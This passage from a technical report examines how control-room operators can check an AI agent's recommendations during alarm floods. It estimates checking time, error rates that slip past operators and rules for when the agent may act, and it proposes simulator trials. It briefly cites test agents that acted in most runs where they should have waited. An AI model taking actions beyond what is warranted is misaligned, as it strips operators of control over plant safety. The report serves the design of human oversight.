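The effect of workload very probably carries over to control rooms. People check less because other tasks compete for their attention, and an alarm flood is a much heavier burden than one extra laboratory task. The effect of rare errors should carry over too, since it arises even when people are careful to avoid mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so the exact percentages are much less likely to carry over.

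Some differences between the experiments and real control rooms make the measured catch rates too high. The container check took eight seconds and gave a certain answer, whereas an operator may need several minutes and several graphics to reach a probable one. The participants also used the system for a few hours at most. An operator who has accepted good advice for two years has had far longer to get out of the habit of checking.

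Other differences should help operators catch more wrong advice than the students did. Operators have more reason to check, because a mistake could kill a colleague, whereas a student who accepted a false warning lost two points towards a small bonus. Operators can also ask a second person to look, which the students could not do.

A plant without data from its own operators could provisionally assume that they catch about half of wrong recommendations in quiet periods and one in ten during a flood. The first figure is near the middle of the range for wrong diagnoses in the life-support task, and the second is close to the rate at which people checked green lights while doing two other tasks. Both figures are rough, and a very reliable agent would justify a lower one for quiet periods. None of these experiments supports assuming that operators reject wrong advice nine times in ten, which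 is how often HSE usually assumes they respond correctly to alarms.

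## Calculating how many recommendations one operator can check

Operators can catch wrong advice only if they have time to check it, so the calculation starts with the time left after alarms and other work. They also have to finish each check early enough for an action to work, and they miss some errors even when they complete a check.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* notes that estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, largely because the interactions differ in length and complexity. A plant therefore has to use its own task times rather than borrow a number from another field.

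### Time left for checking

The time left for checking in a given window is

*T* = *c* × *W* − *n* × *s* − *o*

Here *W* is the length of the window and *c* is the workload ceiling, the largest share of the operator's time that work should fill. The operator handles *n* alarms at *s* seconds each and spends time *o* on control moves, radio calls and other work. Dividing *T* by the time one check takes gives the oversight bandwidth, which should be rounded down because a partial check isn't meaningful.

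Researchers who study people supervising several machines often limit an operator's busy time to 70% of the total. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above that limit. Busy time includes perceiving and thinking as well as acting.

In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the figure to a 1978 study of air traffic control, in which delays grew rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. Later experiments with cruise missiles and drones found a similar limit. Queueing theory also predicts roughly this pattern. By the formula given earlier for random arrivals, the average wait rises from about 1.2 times the handling time at a load of 0.7 to 4.5 times at 0.9.

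Errors seem to increase more gradually than delays. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, 28 people set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The chance of an error rose roughly linearly, from about 28% when participants had been busy for a third of the time to 36% when they had been busy for nine-tenths of it. The effect did not build up from one work period to the next, which supports calculating in short windows. However, 20-minute trials can't show what happens in a flood that lasts all day. None of these studies took place in a chemical plant, so 70% is best treated as a planning figure rather than a point beyond which performance suddenly collapses.

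### How long one check takes

In October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The inquiry criticised the signaller for taking 18 seconds to respond to the alarm. In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) used two methods to estimate how long the response should have taken by adding up its steps.

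For the first, they collected times from 13 studies in aviation, nuclear power and process control:

| Stage | Shortest (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledge it | 1 | 7 |
| Assess it | 2 | 6 |
| Investigate the cause | 6 | 30 |
| Carry out a response | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 17 | 90 |

For the second, they listed every look, decision and hand movement, estimated how long each took from published times, and worked out which could overlap. A person can listen while looking at a screen but can't look at two screens at once. The longest chain of steps that could not overlap took about 19 seconds, so they judged the signaller's response reasonable. Pressing the acknowledge key was not part of that chain, so a quicker way to acknowledge the alarm would not have sped up the response.

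The same method gives a minimum time for checking an AI recommendation. One reading takes about 4.4 seconds, based on the times Stanton and Baber chose for moving a hand to the trackball, moving the cursor, pressing a button, searching a screen and interpreting the result. Five readings take about 22 seconds, not counting the time the operator needs to think about what they mean together.

A more realistic estimate has to include that thinking. For the earlier advice to cut a column's feed because of a loss of cooling, the steps might take this long:

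| Step | Assumed seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice and read the recommendation | 10 |
| Confirm the pressure rise on a second gauge | 10 |
| Find and read the cooling-water flow | 15 |
| Check the reflux pump and drum level | 10 |
| Decide whether the diagnosis fits all the readings | 20 |
| Check the reboiler heat and the time left before a trip | 15 |
| Accept, change or reject the advice | 10 |
| Total | 90 |

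These times apply only if the operator knows where to look and finds nothing unusual. Asking an outside operator to read a local gauge could add a minute or more.

### Three ten-minute windows

The table shows the formula's results for three alarm loads, assuming a 70% ceiling and two minutes of other work for each operator. The last column divides the alarms at Toledo's peak equally between the two board operators.

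| Seconds per operator | 10 alarms | 20 alarms | Toledo's peak, 281 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available under the ceiling | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Alarm handling | 200 | 460 | 2,670 |
| Other work | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Time left | 100 | −160 | −2,370 |
| Complete 90-second checks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that handling an alarm takes 20 seconds in the first case and 23 in the second, close to what professionals needed on the pipeline simulator. The Toledo case uses 19 seconds, the fastest average in that study. Even at that speed, the peak would have required about 89 minutes of work in ten minutes, or nearly 45 minutes from each operator. It would have taken 18 people just to keep up with the alarms, assuming each had the same ceiling and two minutes of other work.

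At 20 alarms, the ceiling does not affect the result, because even an operator who worked without a pause would have only 20 seconds left, too little for a check.

With these inputs, an operator handling ten alarms has time for one check, but an eleventh alarm would leave only 80 seconds, which is too short for a check. This is also the point at which a flood usually begins. The match is partly coincidence, because a slightly longer check or one more radio call would move the limit below ten alarms.

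Dave Strobhar, who founded the Center for Operator Performance, objects to adding up task times in this way. In Chemical Processing's *Expert Insights on Calculating Operator Needs in The Chemical Industry* (2023), he says people estimate time badly and the totals often exceed the length of a shift. He would start by asking, for each task, what happens if it isn't done.

This is a good reason to time the tasks on a simulator instead of asking operators to guess. His question is also useful when the time left is negative, because the operator will have to drop something. If the plant has not decided what that should be, the operator may well drop the check, since skipping it usually has no visible consequence.

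Strobhar also warns against counting "ghost operators", people everyone expects to help but who have no defined duty to do so. HSE's *Human factors* recommends considering whether tasks can move between team members, and a second person could take over the checking. But a plant should count that person only if their job requires them to be there during an upset.

### The deadline for a single recommendation

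An operator may have 100 seconds to spare, but too late to use them. The check and the action must both fit within the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* says the protective system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case, so an average time is not enough for this test.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate how long an operator has to respond after an alarm. They divide the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate at which the measurement is changing, then check the result with a simulation. One of their columns has a pressure alarm at 0.9 bar and a limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute, a rate chosen here as an example, the operator would have 8.8 minutes.

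Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in any of three cases: an overheating compressor, a column with its vapour outlet blocked, and a column running out of liquid at the bottom. Each case allowed well under the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's 2007 guide recommended as the minimum for responding to a safety alarm. An AI recommendation would make the alarm effective only if it saved far more time in diagnosis than it took to produce and check.

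Where the plant has an automatic trip, the operator has even less time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time from there to the design limit. The second part belongs to the safety system. An operator who wants to prevent the trip has only the first part, and in that time the following must all happen:

detection + agent's decision + waiting + check + time for the action to work

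*OperAItor* provides figures for some of these. Its statistical monitor took two minutes to confirm that a reflux pump had stopped and 8.5 minutes to confirm a slowly failing hydrogen vent. The table combines those times with the agents' decision times and the assumed 90-second check:

| Fault and agent | Minutes from fault to trip | Detection | Agent's decision | Check | Minutes left for waiting and action |
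|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops; GPT-5 nano with fixed rules | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Reflux pump stops; GPT-5 nano with simulation | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reflux pump stops; Mistral 7B with simulation | 6.9 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 | −3.4 |
| Hydrogen vent restricted; GPT-5 nano with fixed rules | 167.8 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 157.3 |

An alarm for the stopped pump could save most of the two minutes of detection time. Even then, the slowest agent would not be useful here, and the others would leave the operator little time to hesitate.

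The 90-second figure also depends on the operator putting everything else aside. In the ten-alarm window, the operator has 100 spare seconds in 600, so fitting the check between other tasks would take about nine minutes. By then, the reflux pump fault would have tripped the plant. The operator has to do the check first and let one or two alarms wait, which is reasonable only if the recommendation is clearly more urgent than those alarms.

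The operator must also notice the request. Cummings and Mitchell calculated how many drones one person could control. Including waiting times cut the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because people did not realise that a drone needed attention. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. Letting an agent act unless the operator vetoes it would therefore not remove the problem, because an operator who does not notice the announcement can't veto the action.

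### When the number matters and when the deadline does

A single agent may make few recommendations. In Alhazmi's study, the four configurations averaged 1.9 to 3.6 accepted actions per run, and most runs lasted 48 hours. Even at the agent's maximum rate of one call every 15 minutes, checking its recommendations would take an average of only 60 seconds per ten minutes. An operator with ten alarms could manage that, so the deadline would be the main constraint.

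A longer interval between calls gives the operator more time to check each recommendation, but 15 minutes can be too long for fast faults. *OperAItor*'s nine fastest fault scenarios all tripped the plant in less than 15 minutes. If the software had called the agent just before one of those faults began, it could not have called the agent again before the trip, and the operator would have had no recommendation to check.

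The number of recommendations an operator can check becomes the constraint when agents make requests more often or when there are several agents. An agent that makes a proposal every five minutes, as one could in *OperAItor*, needs 180 seconds of checking per ten minutes, which is more than the operator has when ten alarms arrive in that time. Five agents that each make a proposal every 15 minutes need 300 seconds. HSE warns that workload can drift as new activities are added gradually, and a plant that adds agents one by one could easily exceed the limit even if no single addition seems large.

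Under a formula from robotics, one person can supervise *NT*/*IT* + 1 machines, where *NT* is the time a machine can run without attention and *IT* is the time it then needs attention. An agent that needs a 90-second check every 15 minutes runs alone for 13.5 minutes, so a person with no other work could supervise at most ten. Cummings and Mitchell add the time an agent waits for attention to *IT*. If each request waits three minutes, the limit falls to four.

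Counting requests can also understate the work, because *OperAItor* allows up to three commands in one proposal and each could be wrong. If every extra command adds 30 seconds to the check, a three-command proposal takes 150 seconds and no longer fits in the ten-alarm window.

### Errors that get through

Suppose an agent makes *N* recommendations and a share *q* of them is wrong. The operator has time to check a share *f*, and a check catches a share *h* of the errors. If the operator accepts everything else, the expected number of wrong recommendations that get through is

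*N* × *q* × (1 − *f* × *h*)

For 200 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, this gives:

| Share of recommendations checked | Errors accepted if a check catches 50% | Errors accepted if a check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 2 |
| Half | 7.5 | 6 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

Better checking helps much less when the operator has time to check only half the recommendations. The provisional catch rate for a flood, one in ten, already accounts for skipped checks, so it replaces *f* × *h* in the formula, not just *h*. At that rate, nine of the ten errors get through.

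If the agent needs approval to act and the operator leaves half of its requests unanswered, the wrong recommendations in that half do no harm, but the agent also can't carry out 95 of the 190 correct ones.

A check that catches half of an agent's errors cuts the number accepted by a factor of two, while a check that catches a tenth cuts it by a factor of only 1.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a low-integrity alarm function, including the operator's response, with a reduction factor of up to ten.

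The value of *q* depends on what counts as wrong. In *OperAItor*, the first-ranked diagnosis failed to name a real fault in 2 to 6 of 20 scenarios (10% to 30%), depending on the method. Alhazmi's agents acted in 70% of the runs where they should have waited, but almost always without harm. A plant should at least count harmful actions separately from wrong diagnoses, because a combined rate would be hard to interpret.

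All of *OperAItor*'s methods included a real fault among their top three diagnoses in every scenario. Showing all three would therefore help an operator who had time to compare them. But if each extra diagnosis took 20 seconds to check, the whole check would take 130 seconds, too long for the operator with ten alarms.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the ten-alarm case, which gives 1.11 checks before rounding, and changes one input at a time by a fifth.

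| Input | Starting value | Checks if 20% lower | Checks if 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload ceiling | 70% | 0.18 | 2.04 |
| Number of alarms | 10 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Seconds per alarm | 20 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Seconds of other work | 120 | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| Seconds per check | 90 | 1.39 | 0.93 |

The ceiling has the largest effect on the result, but it is a matter of judgement. Someone who wants to show that operators have time to check can do so by raising the ceiling from 70% to 84%. A plant should therefore choose the ceiling before calculating anything else, and also report the result for a lower and a higher value.

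In practice, the number of alarms in a given period probably matters most, because it can rise from one to several hundred while the ceiling on how many recommendations one operator can check stays within a fairly narrow range.

Faster checks help only if the operator has time left after handling alarms. At 20 alarms there is none, so the operator couldn't check any recommendations even if each check took half as long. To make room for one 90-second check, alarm handling would have to fall from 460 seconds to 210, or from 20 alarms to about nine.

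Strobhar is more optimistic about the alarm load. He thinks good operators with good displays might manage 20 to 25 alarms in ten minutes, Hand reports in *The Keys to Operator Performance*. That may be possible if they only handle alarms, but to leave time for checking one recommendation, an operator with 25 alarms would have to handle each in 8.4 seconds, less than half the fastest average time in the simulator study.

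Reducing operators' other work can free time for checking recommendations. In the ethylene-plant trial that Chemical Processing describes, upset automation cut the operator's control moves from about 120 to eight. If each move takes five seconds and the moves are spread evenly over 45 minutes, the automation saves about 124 seconds per ten minutes, enough for one more check. It would save more time early in an upset if the moves were concentrated there.

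Halving the agent's error rate always halves the number of errors the operator accepts. Raising the share of errors that a check catches from 50% to 75% also halves it, but only if the operator checks every recommendation. If the operator has time to check a quarter of them, the same improvement reduces accepted errors by only about 7%. A more accurate agent therefore helps more than better training in how to check it at a plant whose operators often face alarm floods.

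### If operators ignore most alarms

The formula assumes that operators handle every alarm, but in a severe flood they do not. Yokogawa's *Ensuring effective decision support in a crisis* quotes the Milford Haven accident report's finding that operators at times did nothing but acknowledge alarms. An operator who ignores most alarms has more time to check advice than the formula predicts.

This helps in a moderate flood. Suppose an operator with 20 alarms handles four properly and only notices and acknowledges the other 16, at two seconds each, the shortest time in Stanton and Baber's table. The alarms then take 124 seconds instead of 460, which leaves 176 seconds, enough for one check and nearly enough for two. It would not have helped at Toledo's peak, because the two operators would have had only about 19 seconds each left after acknowledging 281 alarms between them.

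An operator who checks only four of the 20 alarms can miss evidence against the agent's diagnosis. If one alarm contradicts the diagnosis and the operator picks at random, the chance of checking that alarm is 20%. Operators don't pick at random, but the priorities that guide them can be wrong, as they were at Milford Haven. And if a plant has claimed risk reduction for operators' response to some of the alarms, it can't rely on them to ignore only the alarms that are safe to ignore.

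Ignoring alarms to make time for checking can still be the better choice. Suppose it lets the operator check every recommendation, but losing the evidence from those alarms cuts the share of errors caught by checking from 50% to 20%. The operator would miss eight of ten wrong recommendations, compared with all ten if there were no time to check.

Live measurements can replace some of the lost evidence, but only where the operator thinks to look. The 90-second check of the cooling advice does not include the upstream unit, where the unused feed would go. If a vessel there is nearly full, its high-level alarm may be the only sign that cutting the feed is dangerous, and that alarm could easily be one of the 16 the operator acknowledged without reading.

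## Deciding who acts at each level of alarm load

An operator has more time to check an agent's advice when fewer alarms arrive. If the time is still too short, the plant's managers have to decide which actions can go ahead without a check. It is better to start by reducing the number of alarms, because that helps even if the agent is switched off.

### Removing nuisance alarms

Nuisance alarms, which repeat or need no action, are the easiest to remove. Emerson (2026) reports that its software helped the Petromidia refinery in Romania cut its alarms by over 95%, from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. The software ranked the worst nuisance alarms, and engineers then suppressed them or adjusted their limits and priorities. These are the vendor's figures, and the starting figure is for normal operation.

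The refinery now averages about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes. Emerson describes this as within recommended limits, but the EEMUA target it quotes for steady operation is one alarm every ten minutes. If the number of operators did not change, each used to receive about 140 in that time. Nobody can handle that many, so the operators must already have been ignoring most of them. Removing ignored alarms saves little time, but it makes the remaining ones easier to find and believe.

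The software also records peak rates, but Emerson gives none for Petromidia. An average of 3.5 alarms per ten minutes could include 36 hours of flood a month at 51 alarms per ten minutes, if the rate was only one the rest of the time. Emerson (2026) says the refinery now keeps nearly two months of alarm records instead of four or five days. Its engineers should therefore be able to check for such floods.

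*The Connection of Peak Alarm Rates to Plant Incidents* (2012), a conference paper, warns that reviewing alarm settings can lower the average alarm rate without controlling floods. Floods made up largely of repeated alarms are an exception. Engineers can stop many repeats by delaying an alarm for a few seconds, or by not clearing it until the reading is well back inside its limit. CSB (2024) concluded that wider use of these methods would have made Toledo's flood more manageable, but the console would still have been in flood without its six most frequent alarms.

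### Hiding alarms that the plant's state explains

State-based suppression, which the ethylene-plant trial tested, can remove more alarms. An engineer at the American refiner CHS told BIC Magazine that operators shutting down a unit now get a fifth as many alarms. A cut of that size would have reduced Toledo's peak from 281 to 56, which is still more than two people could handle.

*Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, shows how much the benefit of alarm processing depends on the event. Researchers replayed 20 simulated upsets from three nuclear plants. They delayed flickering alarms, merged duplicates, hid milder alarms once a more severe one sounded, and hid alarms that normally follow a reactor trip or the start of emergency cooling.

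| Simulated event | Cut in alarm messages | Alarms still active minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reactor trip | 85–91% | 5–10 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 52–87% | 12–36 |
| Large loss of coolant | 44–61% | 37–65 |
| Loss of outside power | 22–29% | 76–157 |

The methods did worst when the plant lost outside power, largely because nobody had written rules for electrical failures. Suppression therefore helps least in upsets nobody has prepared for, which may also be when operators find the agent's advice hardest to judge.

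Modern screens have made alarm floods worse in some nuclear control rooms. *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen, 2020) reports that operators who once had 20 to 30 alarms on several panels after a reactor trip may now have 150 to 200 on one screen. The researchers trained software on simulator runs to recognise which alarms to expect. In a simulated coolant leak, it marked 36 of 105 alarms as unexpected. Seven of those were among the first 50 alarms, and they pointed to the cause. But during a normal cooldown, the software wrongly marked six of nine new alarms as unexpected.

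Grouping alarms by cause can shorten the list too. Dagnino, Beuthel and colleagues, in *Intelligent Alarm Management directs operators to critical events*, describe ABB software that searches past records for alarms that occur only while another alarm is active and so may be redundant. But hiding such alarms can conceal a new fault. Suppose low reflux flow usually accompanies a stopped-pump alarm, so the software hides the low-flow alarm. If the spare pump then starts against a closed valve, the first pump's alarm is still active, so the software still hides the low-flow alarm, which would show that the spare is not delivering.

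### What suppression can hide

Stanton and colleagues object that suppressing alarms deprives operators of information. They cite a 1989 experiment in which operators made more control moves and took longer to bring the plant under control with a new alarm display that showed 80% fewer alarms. The display also used new colours, so the missing alarms may not have been the reason.

A later experiment found little effect in either direction. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, tested six two-person nuclear crews with different displays and degrees of alarm reduction. EPRI puts the reductions at 50% and 75%. All the crews handled the disturbances, and few performance measures differed significantly. O'Hara and colleagues think the crews compensated by looking for information elsewhere. Six crews are too few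 to rule out a moderate effect, but the results don't support assuming that halving a plant's alarms will improve its operators' performance proportionally.

At Toledo, a rule that hid alarms from bypassed units would have hidden both high-level alarms for the gas plant's tower. Plants should keep high-level alarms visible for any vessel that liquid can still reach.

The operators in EPRI's study strongly opposed removing alarms completely, but accepted a second list they could open with one keystroke. They also reviewed a filter that hid low-priority alarms as the total rose, and wanted to keep about 30% of the alarms it had hidden. The most important precaution with an AI agent is not to hide alarms based on its diagnosis. If it wrongly diagnoses a loss of cooling, the operator needs the alarms that don't fit that diagnosis, so the screen should list them first.

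### What happens when nobody answers

Even with fewer alarms, some requests will get no answer. The rule of authority determines what the agent does then.

| Rule | If the operator does not answer | How that default fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | Nothing happens | A necessary action comes too late |
| Approval only for actions that are hard to reverse | All other actions go ahead | The harm becomes permanent before anyone reverses the action |
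| Action unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | The operator never saw the announcement |
| Advance approval of a bounded set | The agent acts within the bounds and stops there | The plant has changed since the approval |
| Orderly shutdown when nobody can check | The plant shuts down | A false trigger loses production and adds the risks of shutdown and restart |

**Requiring approval for every action** suits quiet periods, when the operator has time and a delay does little harm. But operators can approve an action without noticing that it is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 airliner pilots fly simulated descents in which the automation's proposals conflicted with air traffic control instructions or carried them out wrongly. The pilots often missed the problem, especially under time pressure, and did worst when the automation had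 carried out an instruction wrongly. An approval request should therefore show the exact commands as well as their purpose. It should also expire when the readings behind it change, because the action may no longer suit the plant's condition.

**A veto** is better than approval when a missed action does more harm than a wrong one. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them wrong. The operator answers 30 in time, accepts the right ones and catches half of the wrong ones. On average:

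| | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 0.75 | 66.5 |
| Action unless vetoed | 4.25 | 0 |

Switching from approval to veto adds 66.5 right actions and 3.5 wrong ones, or 19 right actions for each wrong one. If a share *q* of requests is wrong, this ratio is (1 − *q*)/*q*. The operator's skill does not affect the ratio, because the two rules differ only in what happens to unanswered requests. The calculation assumes that unanswered requests are wrong as often as the rest.

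At this error rate, a veto makes sense if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. Starting a spare pump may meet that condition, since at worst it wrecks the pump, but sending naphtha into a bypassed unit does not. The plant should therefore choose the default separately for each action.

A veto also works only if the operator has enough time to use it. At Toledo, a board operator took six or seven minutes to respond to the fuel gas drum's first high-level alarm, although the screen marked it as high priority. A stopped reflux pump can trip a column in about that time. For such fast faults, a veto gives a busy operator almost no control, so the plant should approve the action only if it would let the agent act alone.

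Letting the agent take reversible actions without approval would reduce the number of requests, but reversibility is easy to misjudge. An action counts as reversible only if somebody will notice the problem and reverse it in time. At Toledo, an operator could have closed the naphtha valve in seconds, but closing it could not undo the damage once naphtha had reached the furnaces. A series of small setpoint changes can also do harm that no single change would, so the agent needs a limit on the total change. Some actions that are hard to reverse, such as a shutdown, are the safest ones available, and requiring approval for them could keep a plant running because nobody was free to answer.

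**Advance approval** lets engineers check an action on a quiet day, when they can simulate and debate it. The operator then has fewer requests to answer and fewer actions to take. But the facts behind an approval may change, as when Toledo's refitted drum began spilling water at a reading of 69%. Each approval should therefore list conditions that the software checks immediately before acting, and should lapse whenever someone changes the equipment involved. If engineers can specify the response completely, an ordinary automatic control may be enough, without an agent.

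**Orderly shutdown** is the only one of these defaults that does not depend on the agent being right. Its trigger needs to be chosen in advance, because people in an upset tend to think they can still manage. The new procedure at Toledo uses prolonged high pressure in the crude tower as the trigger, so nobody has to judge how overloaded they are. Messer (2025) records in *Board Action Report* that the refinery put its guidance on unmanageable upsets into several programmes and policies instead of the one the CSB had named, and that the Board accepted this in May 2025. An operator cannot search several documents during an alarm flood, so the trigger should be on the screen.

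The shutdown should be largely automatic, because an overloaded operator has no time to make all the control moves by hand. Fixed logic should start it, so that it still runs if the agent's assessment is wrong. When a full shutdown is unnecessary, a plant may be able to move to a milder safe state, such as circulating oil without fresh feed.

### A second person who only checks

A plant can also assign the checks to someone who handles no alarms. With the same 70% ceiling on workload and 90 seconds per check, that person could complete four checks in ten minutes, however many alarms the board operator had.

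Staffing one checker position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise that to about five people. If floods take up 1% of the time, the checker is needed for about seven hours a month and spends the rest watching an agent that is usually right, which is poor preparation for catching its errors. One checker could serve several consoles, but an upset that spreads through the plant would bring requests from all of them at once.

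Calling someone in is cheaper but slower. The operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for their process, and a fast fault would trip the unit before then. Floods that last for hours, as at Toledo and Milford Haven, leave enough time to call someone in.

The board operator may also have to brief the newcomer. If the briefing takes five minutes, and each check the newcomer takes over saves the operator 75 seconds after allowing for the time to report back, the operator recovers the time only after four checks, or an hour at one recommendation every 15 minutes. A shift supervisor who has followed the upset could do the briefing instead.

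An incomplete briefing could lead the checker to do more harm than good. At Toledo, the plan in the afternoon meeting's notes was to lower the furnace temperature to steady the crude tower, but at handover a night-shift operator was told to restart the tower's cooling flows. A checker who knew only the handover instructions might have rejected advice that matched the meeting's plan.

A dedicated checker makes the most sense for long upsets and for plants where several agents make frequent requests. The checker needs the authority to block an action without first persuading the board operator, and access to evidence the agent did not use.

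### Three bands for one column

This example uses an invented distillation column with one board operator and one agent. The column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar. Software continuously counts the alarms from the last ten minutes. The bands assume 20 seconds per alarm, 90 seconds per check, two minutes of other work and the 70% ceiling. Under these assumptions, the operator has time for two checks at five alarms, one at ten and none at eleven.

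| Alarms in ten minutes | What the agent may do | What the operator checks | What triggers the next band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Recommend any permitted action, and carry it out only after approval | Every recommendation, up to two in ten minutes | A sixth alarm, or a request unanswered for three minutes |
| 6–10 | Cut feed and reboiler heat together by up to 10% in total without asking; request approval for one other action in ten minutes | That request, and whether the last cut lowered the pressure | An eleventh alarm, or a request unanswered for three minutes |
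| 11 or more | Complete the pre-approved cut, but make no requests | Pressure, drum level and cooling-water flow on live gauges | Orderly shutdown if pressure reaches 1.20 bar, if two pressure gauges disagree, or if pressure is still above 1.10 bar after 20 minutes |

An ordinary automatic control starts the spare reflux pump in every band, because that fault leaves no time for a request. If the pressure is rising by 0.02 bar a minute, the shutdown sequence has 7.5 minutes to work before the trip. The safety instrumented system stays independent of the agent and the bands.

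According to EEMUA's guide, as CSB quotes it, operators can be expected to abandon the alarm system above 100 alarms in ten minutes. The column does not need a separate band for that rate because, by this estimate, the operator already has no time for checks above ten alarms in ten minutes.

The alarm count can understate the operator's workload, especially after suppression. In the ethylene trial, state-based alarms cut the total to about five, but without automation the operator still had to make about 120 control moves. Based on alarms alone, that upset would have stayed in the lowest band. The software also moves up one band if the operator makes more than 25 control moves in ten minutes, because at five seconds each, those moves use up the time allowed for other work.

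A sudden flood can pass through the middle band too quickly for the band to be useful. At 28 alarms in ten minutes, the count goes from six to eleven in less than two minutes, which is barely enough time for one check. When the software enters the top band, it cancels any waiting request so that the operator cannot approve it by reflex later. It returns to a lower band only when the count has stayed below five for ten minutes and the operator confirms the change.

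Changing the rules during an upset gives the operator one more thing to track. Alarm displays offer a partial precedent. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* says that ABB and Emerson were considering displays that list alarms by time at low rates and by priority at high ones. Operators can't see a change in an agent's authority the way they can see a list reorder, so every screen should show the current band and what the agent may do in it.

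### Signs that a rule is failing

Very fast approvals are the easiest sign of missed checks to find in the logs. Calling up and interpreting five readings takes about 22 seconds, so an operator who approves a request in five seconds has not done so since the request arrived. A few fast approvals may be reasonable if the operator was already looking at the right screen. If most are fast, the plant should ask for fewer approvals or reduce the operator's other work, because reminding operators to be careful won't give them more time to check.

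A long run without rejections is also suspicious. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and operators catch half of those, the chance that they correctly reject none of 200 recommendations is about 0.6%. Either the agent makes fewer errors than the plant assumed or the operators are catching fewer of them. Engineers can find out which by reviewing a sample of the accepted recommendations.

Vetoes that arrive just after the agent has acted show that operators are noticing problems but the veto window is too short. If the process can't allow a longer window, the action should require approval, or the plant should stop offering it through the agent. Expired approval requests suggest that a band allows more requests than the operator can answer. If operators start hiding the agent's messages, as a Toledo operator hid the two tower alarms for a time, too many of the messages are probably unhelpful.

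The plant should keep a separate record of shutdown overrides, because each one can look sensible by itself. If supervisors repeatedly postpone the shutdown and the plant recovers each time, operators will learn to discuss whether to shut down at 1.20 bar instead of doing it. If that pattern appears, the plant should decide on a quiet day whether the limit is wrong. If it isn't, supervisors should lose the power to postpone the shutdown.

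## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

The bands in that example rest on assumed task times, and most of the evidence on how often people catch wrong advice comes from students doing simplified tasks. A plant can replace both by measuring its own operators in a simulator trial. The trial should test whether operators reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones when alarms arrive as fast as they do in a real upset. If they don't, the plant can't rely on their checks to catch wrong advice.

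Alarm statistics don't show whether operators can check AI recommendations during an alarm flood. In *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) point out that alarm-management software measures the overall load but gives little insight into whether an operator can respond to a particular alarm. They argue that sites relying on this software alone may have little more than an assumption about how operators will perform in a serious upset.

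### Setting up the trial

The best starting point for a test is an alarm flood from the site's own records. Engineers should recreate the original faults in a simulator that responds to the controls, because in a replay of the recorded data the pressure might keep rising even after the operator had cut the feed. They should then add the alarms from other units and the radio and phone calls.

*Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) describes sessions that a plant could adapt. Thirteen qualified operators from a British plant took one exercise and seven took another, each lasting about 90 minutes. A tutor introduced faults on a timed script, so every operator in an exercise met the same alarms in the same order. The sessions were part of the site's refresher training, which kept the cost down. Only two to four alarms arrived every ten minutes, so a trial of AI advice would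 also need sessions at rates above ten alarms per ten minutes and near the site's recorded peak.

Atkinson asked the operators to rate how useful each alarm was. Their agreement was 0.18 in one exercise and 0.20 in the other, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The usual minimum for serious decisions is 0.8. A plant should therefore not judge an agent by asking operators whether its advice was useful.

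The trial should test operators alone, the agent alone, and operators with the agent. Each operator should face different upsets with and without the agent, and half the operators should start with the agent. Suppose 12 of 40 upsets end badly with operators alone, four with the agent alone, and four with both. The agent is clearly worth having, but the operators' check has added no measurable benefit. If eight end badly with both instead, the operators may be overruling good advice.

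Engineers can run the agent alone hundreds of times overnight to get a good estimate of how often it is wrong. They then need the expensive sessions with operators only to measure how many errors people catch.

### Planting errors and misleading instruments

The most realistic wrong recommendations are the agent's own, saved from runs in which it worked alone. The test set should include wrong diagnoses, an extra step in an otherwise correct list, needless actions, and advice to keep running when the plant should shut down. In some runs the agent should also fail to mention a developing problem.

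Engineers should also freeze or bias some gauges that both the agent and the operator use. In some runs, a second gauge on the screen should show the true value. In others, the operator should be able to get it only by asking an outside operator, played by an instructor who answers after a realistic delay. In a few runs, nothing should reveal the error. The plant should score these three kinds of run separately, because an error that nobody could have caught calls for a better instrument rather than more training.

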